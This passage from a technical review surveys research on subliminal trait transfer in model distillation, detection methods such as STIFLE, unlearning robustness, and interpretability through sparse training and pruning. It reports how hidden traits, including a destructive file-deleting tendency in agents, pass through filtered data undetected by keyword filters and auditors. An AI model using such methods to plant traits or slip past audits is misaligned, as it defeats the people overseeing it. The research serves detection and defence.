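| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
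| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Only the same-model rows meet the theorem's condition. "Same initial weights" means that the models had the same random weights before pretraining, but pretraining on differently ordered data then made their weights diverge. The theorem therefore doesn't explain transfer in the other rows. That transfer is usually far weaker, and the strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came from long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

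Using a different model for the student may no longer reduce trait transfer when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, as in NVIDIA and Mistral's prune-then-distill method. In Tang and colleagues' tests of this kind of training, every student chose the teacher's animal with a higher probability than its control did, and transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model. But these students could learn the teacher's probability for the word "bear" directly, even though no training text mentioned bears. In one test with a teacher and student of different sizes, which used only the teacher's ten most probable tokens, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all of the transfer.

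If one student fails to pick up a teacher's trait, an evaluator shouldn't conclude that other students will too. Pythia-160M passed its preference on to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them when they were the teachers. A teacher's own behaviour also doesn't fully predict what it passes on. Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to give teachers a preference for bears. When they moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start, the teacher stayed about as biased but passed on much less of the preference.

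Developers' records can also be wrong about whether models started from the same weights. Tang and colleagues found that some released Pythia models described as having different initial weights actually had the same ones, and had to retrain two models.

### How numbers can carry a preference

Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement, one of four main accounts of how traits transfer. In this account, making one token more probable also makes an unrelated one more probable, so a student that learns to favour certain numbers also favours "owl". Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still transferred after they removed the entangled tokens from the training data. They attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, the few positions at which teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Nief and colleagues reported that ignoring those positions during training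 eliminated the effect.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift in the teacher's activations caused by its prompt, and treated that shift as a steering vector $v$. Teachers without the prompt also passed on the trait when the researchers added $v$ to their activations. When the researchers kept the prompt but removed $v$, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. The student acquired a similar vector, and resetting its activations along that direction removed over half of the trait.

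This account helps explain the prompted teachers that the theorem leaves out. If we treat the prompt as a shift $v$ in the activations, the derivation above works with $v$ in place of $\Delta_T$, so the student's first gradient either pushes its activations towards $v$ or doesn't push them at all. The account also predicts which traits fail to pass to the student. Blank and colleagues compared 16 animals and found that the better a vector steered the untrained model towards an animal, the more strongly the student tended to prefer that animal after training (a correlation of 0.75). They acknowledge that a single vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

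Liu and colleagues follow the trait through training. They give each response $r$ to a prompt $p$ a preference gap,

$$G(p,r) = \log P(r\mid \text{biased},p) - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r\mid \text{neutral}_k,p),$$

which compares its probability under the biased system prompt with its average log-probability under $K$ neutral ones. For responses written by the biased teacher, the expected gap is an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative. Each response then pushes the student slightly along the trait direction, and the pushes add up. The gap correlated only weakly with the effect of a single response (0.05 to 0.27) but strongly with the drift after 200 steps (0.77 to 0.85). Some of that contrast is statistical, because the strong correlations compare just ten groups of responses, and averaging within groups removes noise.

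Most of these accounts are compatible. Divergence tokens explain where the signal lies in the data, the preference gap explains how it accumulates, and the steering vector explains what the student ends up with. Token entanglement has the least support. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared several measures with the actual pattern of transfer in 12 settings. The measure based on steering with the teacher's vector correlated with that pattern at 0.35 to 0.81, while two measures based on entanglement correlated at −0.13 to 0.44.

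The location of the signal also seems to depend on the model. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with independent random numbers that had the same frequencies. This replacement data kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A test based only on number frequencies could therefore work well on one model and miss most of the signal in another.

### How easily the effect disappears

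Most experiments train the student with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small update to them. The update's rank limits its complexity. Nief and colleagues found that transfer usually peaked at a middle rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and vanished when they trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights or used plain gradient descent.

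Calling the effect an artifact seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues got traits to transfer in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent. This needed a much higher learning rate than Adam, so a failed transfer may just mean that the researchers chose unsuitable settings. An evaluator can't rule out the effect just because a developer trained all the weights.

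The system prompt matters even more for testing. Nief and colleagues used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT when they trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers. That fell to 13.0% with an empty prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. An evaluator who used the wrong prompt would have found nothing unusual. The comparison with an untrained model also has to use the same prompt, because the prompt changes which animals a model names.

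Estimates also differ on how much data is needed for traits to transfer. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. But when Tang and colleagues trained student models on the teacher's probabilities, a few hundred texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. A small dataset may therefore still pass on traits if it includes the teacher's probabilities.

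### Related traits

A student may also acquire a relative of its teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers each of 30 traits in turn, such as a favourite colour, and measured what happened to all 30 in the student. Each entry of their transfer matrix is the average change in the log-probability of answer $z'$ after training on data from a teacher with trait $z$:

$$\mathrm{SL}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)},$$

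where $q$ runs over ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?"

Transfer was stronger within groups of similar traits than between groups in all 30 combinations of model, data type and training method. The teacher's trait gained the most in 222 of 900 cases, compared with the 30 expected if the gains were random. In the other 678, a different trait gained more. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". An evaluator should therefore also test traits similar to the suspected one. All of these students shared a starting model with their teachers, so the results may differ for other pairs.

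### Agents that delete things

Preferences for animals are harmless, and Nature Asia notes that Cloud and colleagues describe the traits they studied as simplistic. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a more worrying trait in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for 400 safe tasks such as listing directories. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns like "delet\*" and "wipe", and trained the student on the rest.

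On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student's first real action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. Some of the gap may come from training on short plans in general, so Dang and colleagues trained another student on data from a teacher that had learned the same tasks with reversible actions. In this control, distillation by itself made agents more destructive, but only when they couldn't investigate before acting. The better evidence comes from an environment where they could investigate first. There, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

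This transfer is less clearly subliminal. Plans for handling files are much more closely related to deleting files than numbers are to owls, and a teacher inclined to delete might describe files differently even when it deletes nothing. The filter may also have added a clue. It kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans in the three runs, but at least 397 for the controls, so the student saw an unusual selection of plans. As Dang and colleagues point out, an auditor who checks plans one at a time can miss a pattern that the filter created across the set.

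### What filtering and behavioural tests can do

Filtering is still worth doing because it removes open references to a trait. But it can't show that the data is free of the trait, since traits were passed on through filtered data in the number experiments. In Dang and colleagues' tests, neither keyword filtering nor a language model that audited each example prevented transfer. Paraphrasing is an uncertain remedy. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that it destroys the signal, but Blank and colleagues found that a teacher's paraphrases can carry a trait.

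*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing examples by how well they agree with a prompted teacher. An evaluator should therefore ask which models filtered or ranked the data, as well as which ones wrote it.

Testing the student for named traits takes little compute. With 300 independent answers, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers. The evaluator should test with the deployment system prompt first, then with the training prompt if the developer will share it, and compare the results with those of a control student trained on data from a neutral teacher. The format of the question also affects whether a trait appears. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) trained students on written reasoning and found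 little sign of the trait until they asked the students to reason before answering.

A developer who can still retrain the student has more options. Using a different base model for the student usually weakens transfer from sampled text, as the table above shows, though not reliably. If the trait is known, Liu and colleagues' method penalizes the student when it drifts too far along the trait direction. This lowered misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. Liminal training, which keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, doesn't require knowing the trait. It had worked on small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it only delayed the transfer, lowering accuracy from 55.28% to 48.97%.

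### Searching for a trait nobody has named

Egan and colleagues developed a method called STIFLE for traits that nobody has thought to test for. The suspected teacher writes datasets for $m$ different tasks, and the tester fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each, which produces weight updates $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_m$. If the teacher puts the same trait into everything it writes, all the updates should contain it to a similar degree, while they should differ in the skills that each task requires. STIFLE takes the average update $\bar\Delta$ and divides out the variation between tasks:

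$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}, \qquad S = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^{\top}.$$

Suppose the updates have an average size of 1 along the trait direction, with a variance of 0.01, and an average size of 5 along an independent skill direction, with a variance of 6.25. The skill component of the average update is five times as large as the trait component, but dividing each average by its variance gives the trait a weight of 100 and the skill a weight of only 0.8.

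Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks, including word lists, news summaries and maths solutions. They computed $\hat u$ from nine tasks and subtracted it from the update for the tenth. On the tasks where they measured performance, some strength of subtraction removed the preference without reducing performance. Finding that strength requires a test for the trait, so the tester has to identify the trait before removing it.

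To identify the trait, Egan and colleagues subtracted more and more of the component, up to several times the original amount, until the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting more than the whole component pushes the model in the opposite direction, yet the model brought up the animal when asked about animals it liked and about animals it disliked. A tester would learn that the trait concerns owls, but not whether the teacher loved or hated them. Adding the component instead of subtracting it might settle that.

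STIFLE depends on the trait being consistent across tasks, unnecessary for them, and separate from how the tasks vary. Conditions in the experiments were favourable because the same system prompt produced the trait in every dataset. STIFLE could easily miss a backdoor that appears only after a certain trigger, a case Egan and colleagues leave to future work. They argue that an inconsistent trait is less of a threat, but a model that only rarely deletes files could still do serious harm.

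STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait. Anything the teacher does consistently, such as writing short answers, could produce one. Running STIFLE on a neutral teacher's data would show which directions come from ordinary distillation.

| Check | Needs a named trait? | Main use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data | Usually | Removes open references | Leaves statistical signals and may create one by selection |
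| Testing the student | Yes | Confirms a suspected trait | Misses related traits and traits tied to another prompt |
| Changing the student's base model | No | Usually weakens transfer from sampled text | Some pairs still transfer strongly |
| Limiting drift in training | Yes | Suppresses a known trait | Covers only the direction it monitors |
| STIFLE | No | Suggests what to test for | Misses inconsistent traits and always returns something |

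STIFLE is most useful to someone who has access to the teacher and the base model, and enough compute for about ten fine-tuning runs. An outside evaluator who has only the student can run only behavioural tests.

### Distilling a model after unlearning

Distillation can also fail to pass on some of a teacher's knowledge. Developers sometimes use further training, called unlearning, to make a model stop showing dangerous knowledge. The knowledge often remains in the weights, and a little more training can bring it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained students with random initial weights on the outputs of unlearned models. The students learned their teachers' visible behaviour, but the suppressed knowledge was much harder to restore in them than in the teachers.

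This doesn't contradict subliminal learning, because transfer is strongest when the student and teacher start from the same weights, and a randomly initialized student doesn't. It probably also matters that knowledge suppressed by unlearning may hardly affect the teacher's outputs, whereas a preference for owls slightly changes the numbers a teacher writes. Neither reason guarantees that a particular student has inherited nothing unwanted.

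Lee, Foote and colleagues also distilled an unlearned model into a copy of itself with noise added to the weights. More noise made the unlearning more robust but required more training. Their experiments didn't use pruned students, but the results suggest that a pruned student may keep much of what its parent was supposed to forget, because it starts with many of the parent's weights. An evaluator can check by briefly training the student and a model that never had the knowledge on related material, then comparing how quickly each gains that knowledge.

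### Students pruned from their own teacher

None of these experiments tested a pruned student, so we can also only infer whether one meets the shared-start condition. That depends on when the teacher acquired its trait.

If the parent had the trait before pruning, the student may have kept it in the surviving weights. Distillation from the parent can then restore whatever pruning damaged, including the trait. The evaluator should test the model right after pruning and again after distillation, because a trait present at both points didn't need the training data to pass it on.

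Suppose instead that the developer prunes a copy of the parent, and the teacher is a version of the parent that later acquired a trait. The student starts at $\theta_0 - r$, where $r$ contains the removed weights, and the teacher is at $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta_T$. If every weight can still change, the earlier derivation becomes

$$\Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(J\Delta_T)^{\top}(Jr)\big].$$

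The second term comes from repairing the pruning damage and can have either sign. After very light pruning it is small, and the student nearly meets the condition. After heavy pruning it can outweigh the first term, so the theorem does not guarantee transfer, although transfer could still happen once the student has repaired the damage.

The condition does not hold for teachers from unrelated model families, such as the outside models whose text NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that transfer from such teachers would usually be weak but not impossible.

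A direct experiment would start by planting a harmless preference in a copy of the parent. This copy would then teach two students using text unrelated to the preference. One student would be pruned from the original parent, and the other would have the same shape but random starting weights. Two more students, built the same way, would learn from the original parent. If the preference appears only in the pruned student taught by the altered copy, the shared weights made the difference. Repeating the experiment at several levels of pruning would show how much of the parent a student can lose before the effect disappears.

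## Producing models that are easier to inspect

Inspectors usually work with models that were not designed for inspection. Developers can make inspection easier by training a network with very few connections, adding an interpretability score to an architecture search, or training a student to copy part of its teacher's mechanism as well as its outputs. They might also hope that ordinary pruning makes a network clearer as a side effect.

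"Easier to inspect" can mean that a model has fewer parts, or that each part has a single role, so that one label for a neuron is right wherever the neuron is active. It can also mean that people's explanations of the model correctly predict what it does on new inputs. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a network with half as many neurons has fewer parts, but each neuron may have to represent more concepts if the network still has to represent the same ones. Correct predictions matter most to an inspector, but they take the most work to test, so most studies count parts or check roles instead.

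### Training with most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small transformers trained on Python code with as few as one in 1,000 weights nonzero. Training starts with a dense network. After every step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number it keeps. Unlike ordinary pruning, which removes weights from an already trained network, this procedure imposes sparsity while the network is learning. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream has less opportunity to mix unrelated concepts.

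To measure the effect, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Every node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, gets a trainable number $\tau_i$, and its activation $x_i$ becomes

$$\tilde{x}_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0,\\ \bar{x}_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

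where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average over the training text. The search minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the size of the circuit. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The size of the circuit is its number of edges, meaning non-zero weights between the nodes that remain.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues ablated only a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

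The factor of 16 probably overstates the difference, because it counts edges although the search removes nodes. If a circuit keeps 20 nodes in each of two adjacent layers, a dense matrix connects them with 400 edges, whether or not the task needs them all, while a matrix with 5% of its weights nonzero connects them with about 20 edges. Some of the gap therefore follows from the sparsity itself. Edge counts still matter to anyone tracing the connections, but a fairer comparison would also remove unneeded edges from the dense circuits. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better.

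### How one sparse circuit closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string has to close, a later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it. The sign of the copied signal determines whether the score of the double or single mark rises, so that the closing mark matches the opening one.

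The two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also found that only some of the nodes had the same meaning across the whole training text.

Their second circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, is better evidence that an explanation can predict behaviour. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and another compares that average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one among 10. The explanation therefore implies that the model will close a long nested list with only one bracket, and that stray open brackets in a comment will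 make it close a flat list with two. Both predictions were right, and the long-list failure also occurred in dense models of similar ability.

These examples are favourable because Gao and colleagues chose three of the 20 tasks that looked simple. They spent about a day explaining each one. The channels in the bracket explanation have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the 59 channels and neurons that the explanation leaves out add another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task.

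### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have one role across a model's whole training distribution. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs that identify such places in a text. Let $D$ be the rise in loss when the weight is zero everywhere, $D_{\text{in}}$ the rise when it is zero only where the program says it matters, and $D_{\text{out}}$ the rise when it is zero only elsewhere. The program's score is

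$$\min\left(1-\frac{D_{\text{out}}}{D},\ \frac{D_{\text{in}}}{D}\right).$$

If $D$ is 0.010, $D_{\text{in}}$ is 0.009 and $D_{\text{out}}$ is 0.002, the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of the text. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that met both criteria on text the language model had not seen. The stricter test uses ten separate samples of text and requires a reliably high average.

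| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract's range for sparse models, 12% to 31%, matches neither column. The two short-story models are the best to compare because they share an architecture and a training set, whereas code may be easier to describe than prose. The sparse model has about 100 non-zero weights for every 5,000 in the dense model. At the stricter rates, about 10 of those 100 have a good description, compared with 75 of the 5,000. So the dense model has more weights with a good description, but it also has about 4,925 without one, compared with 90 in the sparse model.

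These descriptions predict when a weight matters but not how it affects the output. They also cover only MLP weights. Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights fail the stricter test.

### Is the circuit what the model uses?

A circuit that can do a task on its own may not be the mechanism the full model uses. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) draws on Jacob Drori's critique of circuits in weight-sparse models and describes two ways this can happen. First, if the search trains the circuit on correct answers rather than the model's own answers, the circuit can follow a rule the model doesn't use. Second, normalisation layers divide activations by their overall size, which can change when other nodes are ablated. For example, a signal of 1 comes out as 0.1 when the scale is 10, but as 0.5 if ablation reduces the scale to 2. A component that was too weak to matter in the full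 model may then determine the circuit's answer.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Their successful predictions about the unpruned model are therefore stronger evidence for the bracket explanation than the circuit's score. An inspector can ask for the same kind of evidence about any circuit.

### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Keeping fewer non-zero weights makes circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect these models ever to reach frontier ability.

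They therefore tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention layer and MLP. The training loss penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through.

In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test with a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests show that the bridge can find directions that influence the dense model, but not that the dense model calculates its answer by the same steps. A stronger test would use the sparse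 model's circuit to predict surprising failures, then check for them in the dense model. Zhang also cites a method by Yan and colleagues that rewrites a trained model's weights as products of sparse matrices and finds smaller circuits, which would avoid training a second model from scratch.

### Adding an interpretability score to a search

An architecture search can optimise for interpretability only if software can measure it. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, used a substitute that they call introspectability. (The interpretable searches in an earlier section explain why designs score well, whereas this one tries to make the trained network itself clearer.) For each class $c$ of images, they average the activations of every layer and join the averages into one long vector $\bar\Phi^{(c)}$. With $C$ classes, the score is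 the average cosine distance between pairs of these vectors:

$$\frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c<k}\left(1-\frac{\bar\Phi^{(c)}\cdot\bar\Phi^{(k)}}{\lVert\bar\Phi^{(c)}\rVert\,\lVert\bar\Phi^{(k)}\rVert}\right).$$

One form of architecture search is based on the idea that a network is easier to understand if it processes different classes differently. The search scores every candidate on accuracy and on this property, called introspectability. It looks for the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design beats on both scores, instead of combining the scores into a single fitness value. The developer then picks a compromise from that set.

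On CIFAR-10, the highest introspectability rose from 0.328 in a search for accuracy alone to 0.552 in a search for both, while the best accuracy hardly changed (87.7% and 87.9%). But the most introspectable network was not the most accurate one, and the Pareto front shows a clear trade-off between the two measures. Highly introspectable networks tend to have more pooling layers, which average neighbouring values, and fewer convolutions. Some networks with high introspectability scores were no more accurate than guessing. Developers can also add the score to each network's training loss, but this slowed training by several orders of magnitude.

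A search could raise this score without producing a network that people find clearer. Carmichael and colleagues describe adding useless blocks after the final layer and bypassing them, which raises the score without affecting the answer. A less contrived way is to remove activations that classes share. Suppose two classes have average activations $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$, so their distance is about 0.01. If the network stops producing the shared 10, the distance becomes 1, although the activations that distinguish the classes have not changed.

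Rotating the activations also leaves cosine distance unchanged, so a network in which each neuron responds to one class can score the same as one in which every neuron responds to a blend of classes. The score therefore doesn't measure whether each part has a single role, and it doesn't count the parts.

Carmichael and colleagues found a practical use for the high-scoring networks. They deliberately mislabelled 20% of the data and flagged images whose activations were far from the average for their class. At one cut-off, networks with high introspectability detected about 20% more of the wrong labels. But software, not people, detected these errors, and it used nearly the same distances that the search had optimised. A developer who uses such a score should therefore test the final candidate networks on a measure that the search never used, preferably one that involves people.

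### Distilling a circuit

Ordinary distillation trains a student only on its teacher's outputs, so the student can end up without a counterpart to one of the teacher's attention heads, as DistilGPT2 did with GPT2. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) also trains chosen heads in the student to behave like heads in the teacher. For this, the developer needs access to the teacher's activations, a known circuit for the ability in question, and a student that already has some of that ability.

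The first step is to match the heads. Wadhwa and colleagues ablate each relevant head in both models and pair student heads with teacher heads whose ablation has a similar effect. But their formula measures both effects from the student's starting accuracy, $P_s$:

$$\Big|\big(P_s-P_s^{\text{ablated}}\big)-\big(P_s-P_t^{\text{ablated}}\big)\Big| = \big|P_t^{\text{ablated}}-P_s^{\text{ablated}}\big|.$$

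The starting accuracy cancels, so the formula matches heads by the accuracy left after ablation rather than the accuracy lost. With a teacher at 85% and a student at 72%, a student head whose ablation lowers accuracy by 5 points would match a teacher head whose ablation lowers it by 18. Even a correct match on importance wouldn't show that two heads do the same thing, since heads with different functions can be equally important.

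The second step adds a term to the training loss for every matched pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(K_s,K_t)\big), \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}.$$

$K_s$ and $K_t$ are tables of how similar each pair of prompts is in the student head's and the teacher head's representations, and $H$ subtracts averages. CKA (centred kernel alignment) is 1 if the two heads group the prompts in the same way. The heads can have different sizes and coordinates.

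The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the entity-tracking task, the model has to recall which object is in which box. In the theory-of-mind task, it has to work out where a character believes an object is after someone has moved it without the character seeing. The table gives accuracy in percent. Teacher accuracy was 85% on entity tracking and 76% on theory of mind.

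| Student | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 68 | 72 | 55 | 58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights trained | 75 | 78 | 60 | 63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads trained | 73 | 77 | 59 | 62 |
| Same, plus CKA on whole layers | 74 | 79 | 59 | 63 |
| Same, plus CKA on matched heads | 77 | 82 | 64 | 65 |
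| Same, plus CKA on random pairs | 58 | 63 | 49 | 49 |

The comparison with whole layers is the most informative, because pairing heads at random does harm and is easy to beat. Matched heads did 2 to 5 points better than whole layers, a modest gain that appeared on both tasks and at both sizes.

Wadhwa and colleagues examined the 1-billion-parameter student's internals on new entity-tracking prompts, because better accuracy doesn't prove that the student copied the teacher's mechanism. CKA similarity between matched student and teacher heads had risen from 0.37 to 0.71, but the training directly rewarded this similarity. Attention is better evidence because the training didn't directly reward it. In three student heads matched to teacher heads that fetch the object, the share of attention on the correct object rose from 37% to 56%, compared with 44% after training on answers alone. The causal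 importance of the student's heads also became more similar to that of their matches in the teacher, with the rank correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.55.

Eighteen of the 20 most important heads also belonged to the trained circuit, compared with 16 after training on answers alone. This result is weaker than it sounds, because all 20 belonged to the circuit before any distillation.

Circuit distillation may make an existing explanation of one of the teacher's abilities fit the student better, but it doesn't give the student fewer parts or parts with clearer roles. An evaluator could test the fit directly by using the teacher's circuit to predict which prompts the student will get wrong.

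### Does ordinary pruning make a network clearer?

The early evidence came from image classifiers. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that training with pruning produces small networks whose neurons form groups, with stronger connections within groups than between them. This structure was often more pronounced than in random networks with equally sparse weights. Such groups would help an inspector if each had its own function, but strong connections alone don't establish that.

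Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, counted the interpretable units in pruned networks. They compared the parts of an image that activated each unit most strongly with the parts people had labelled as, say, a dog or a striped texture, and called the unit interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the two areas combined. Pruning never increased the number of interpretable units in ResNet-50. The number stayed about the same until pruning began to lower accuracy, with roughly 10% to 17% of the weights left.

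The number of interpretable units can stay steady while individual units change. When Frankle and Bau pruned 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable remained so, and about 70% of those still recognised the same concept, so only about 56% of the original labels were still correct. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their values from an early point in training and retrained, which may have caused many of these changes. Pruning with only light retraining might preserve more labels.

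In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) evaluated pruned versions of GoogLeNet with an automatic measure called the mechanistic interpretability score. It measures how well visual similarity to images that activate a unit strongly or weakly predicts the unit's response to other images. The correlation between this score and the amount of pruning was only 0.092.

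That null result is weak evidence, because the score itself may be faulty. Networks with an accuracy of 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes, still scored high. Those scores could be valid, since a unit that responds to red images is predictable even in a network that gets every answer wrong, but the score therefore can't be used to tell whether anyone understands the network's decisions. The score was also low for the final layer, where each unit represents one class and should be among the easiest to predict.

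Pruning has mixed effects on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that seem to have influenced a decision. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each map fell on the object in the image. As pruning lowered accuracy, the scores of two convolutional networks held steady or rose, while those of vision transformers mostly fell. They also report "sweet spots" where accuracy and map scores both improved. Some of these could easily be due to chance, because the study compared four networks, several kinds of map and many levels of pruning.

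The measure also assumes that a good map marks the object. If the network recognises a fish by the hands holding it, a map that marks the hands is correct but scores badly. A pruned network's maps could therefore score higher because its decisions changed, because the maps got worse, or both.

### Comparing pruned models with a retrained control

Zhang made the most careful comparison, using vision transformers pruned with Wanda or by magnitude and then retrained. Retraining alone can make a pruned model differ from its parent, so Zhang also retrained the parent without pruning it.

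| | Parent | Retrained only | Wanda, 70%, retrained | Wanda, 90%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of weights (higher is more modular) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well neurons separate classes (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 0.24 points above parent | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Saliency maps' advantage over random maps | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

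In the second row, pruning by 70% lowered the score for how specific neurons are to one class, compared with the parent. Retraining alone, the control, lowered it even further, so the drop after pruning is not evidence that pruning itself makes neurons less specific.

Pruning made the weights much more modular, but it didn't reduce the number of nodes in the circuits for individual classes. At 70% and 90% pruning, these circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights, roughly matching the reduction across the whole network, but slightly more nodes. The increase in nodes may come partly from the method, since ablation disrupts pruned networks more easily. With another form of ablation, one heavily pruned model showed no clear difference in circuit size.

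Zhang explains the contrast with Gao and colleagues' results by arguing that when a network is trained with few weights, its computation can form around them, while pruning removes weights from a computation that has already formed. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in the kind of model, the tasks and the units they count. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test the explanation.

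Finding a circuit before pruning can still be worthwhile, because a developer could use it to decide which weights to protect. After removing 70% of the weights with Wanda and no retraining, Zhang restored only the removed weights inside each class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' log-probabilities, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For example, pruning reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%.

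### Extracting a model for one task

A developer who needs a model for only one task can remove the parts that task doesn't need. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2025) did this with GPT-2 Small in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Their method works from the last layer to the first, replacing each attention head's output with its average. If this changes the predictions on the task by less than a set threshold, the method deletes the head and keeps only the average as a constant. It can do the same with MLPs.

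| Task | Parameters removed | Accuracy | Known circuit heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third letter of an acronym | 64% | 78.6% | 40% |
| Indirect object ("Mary and John") | 72% | 96.5% | 36% |
| A later year in the same century | 83% | 99.8% | 25% |

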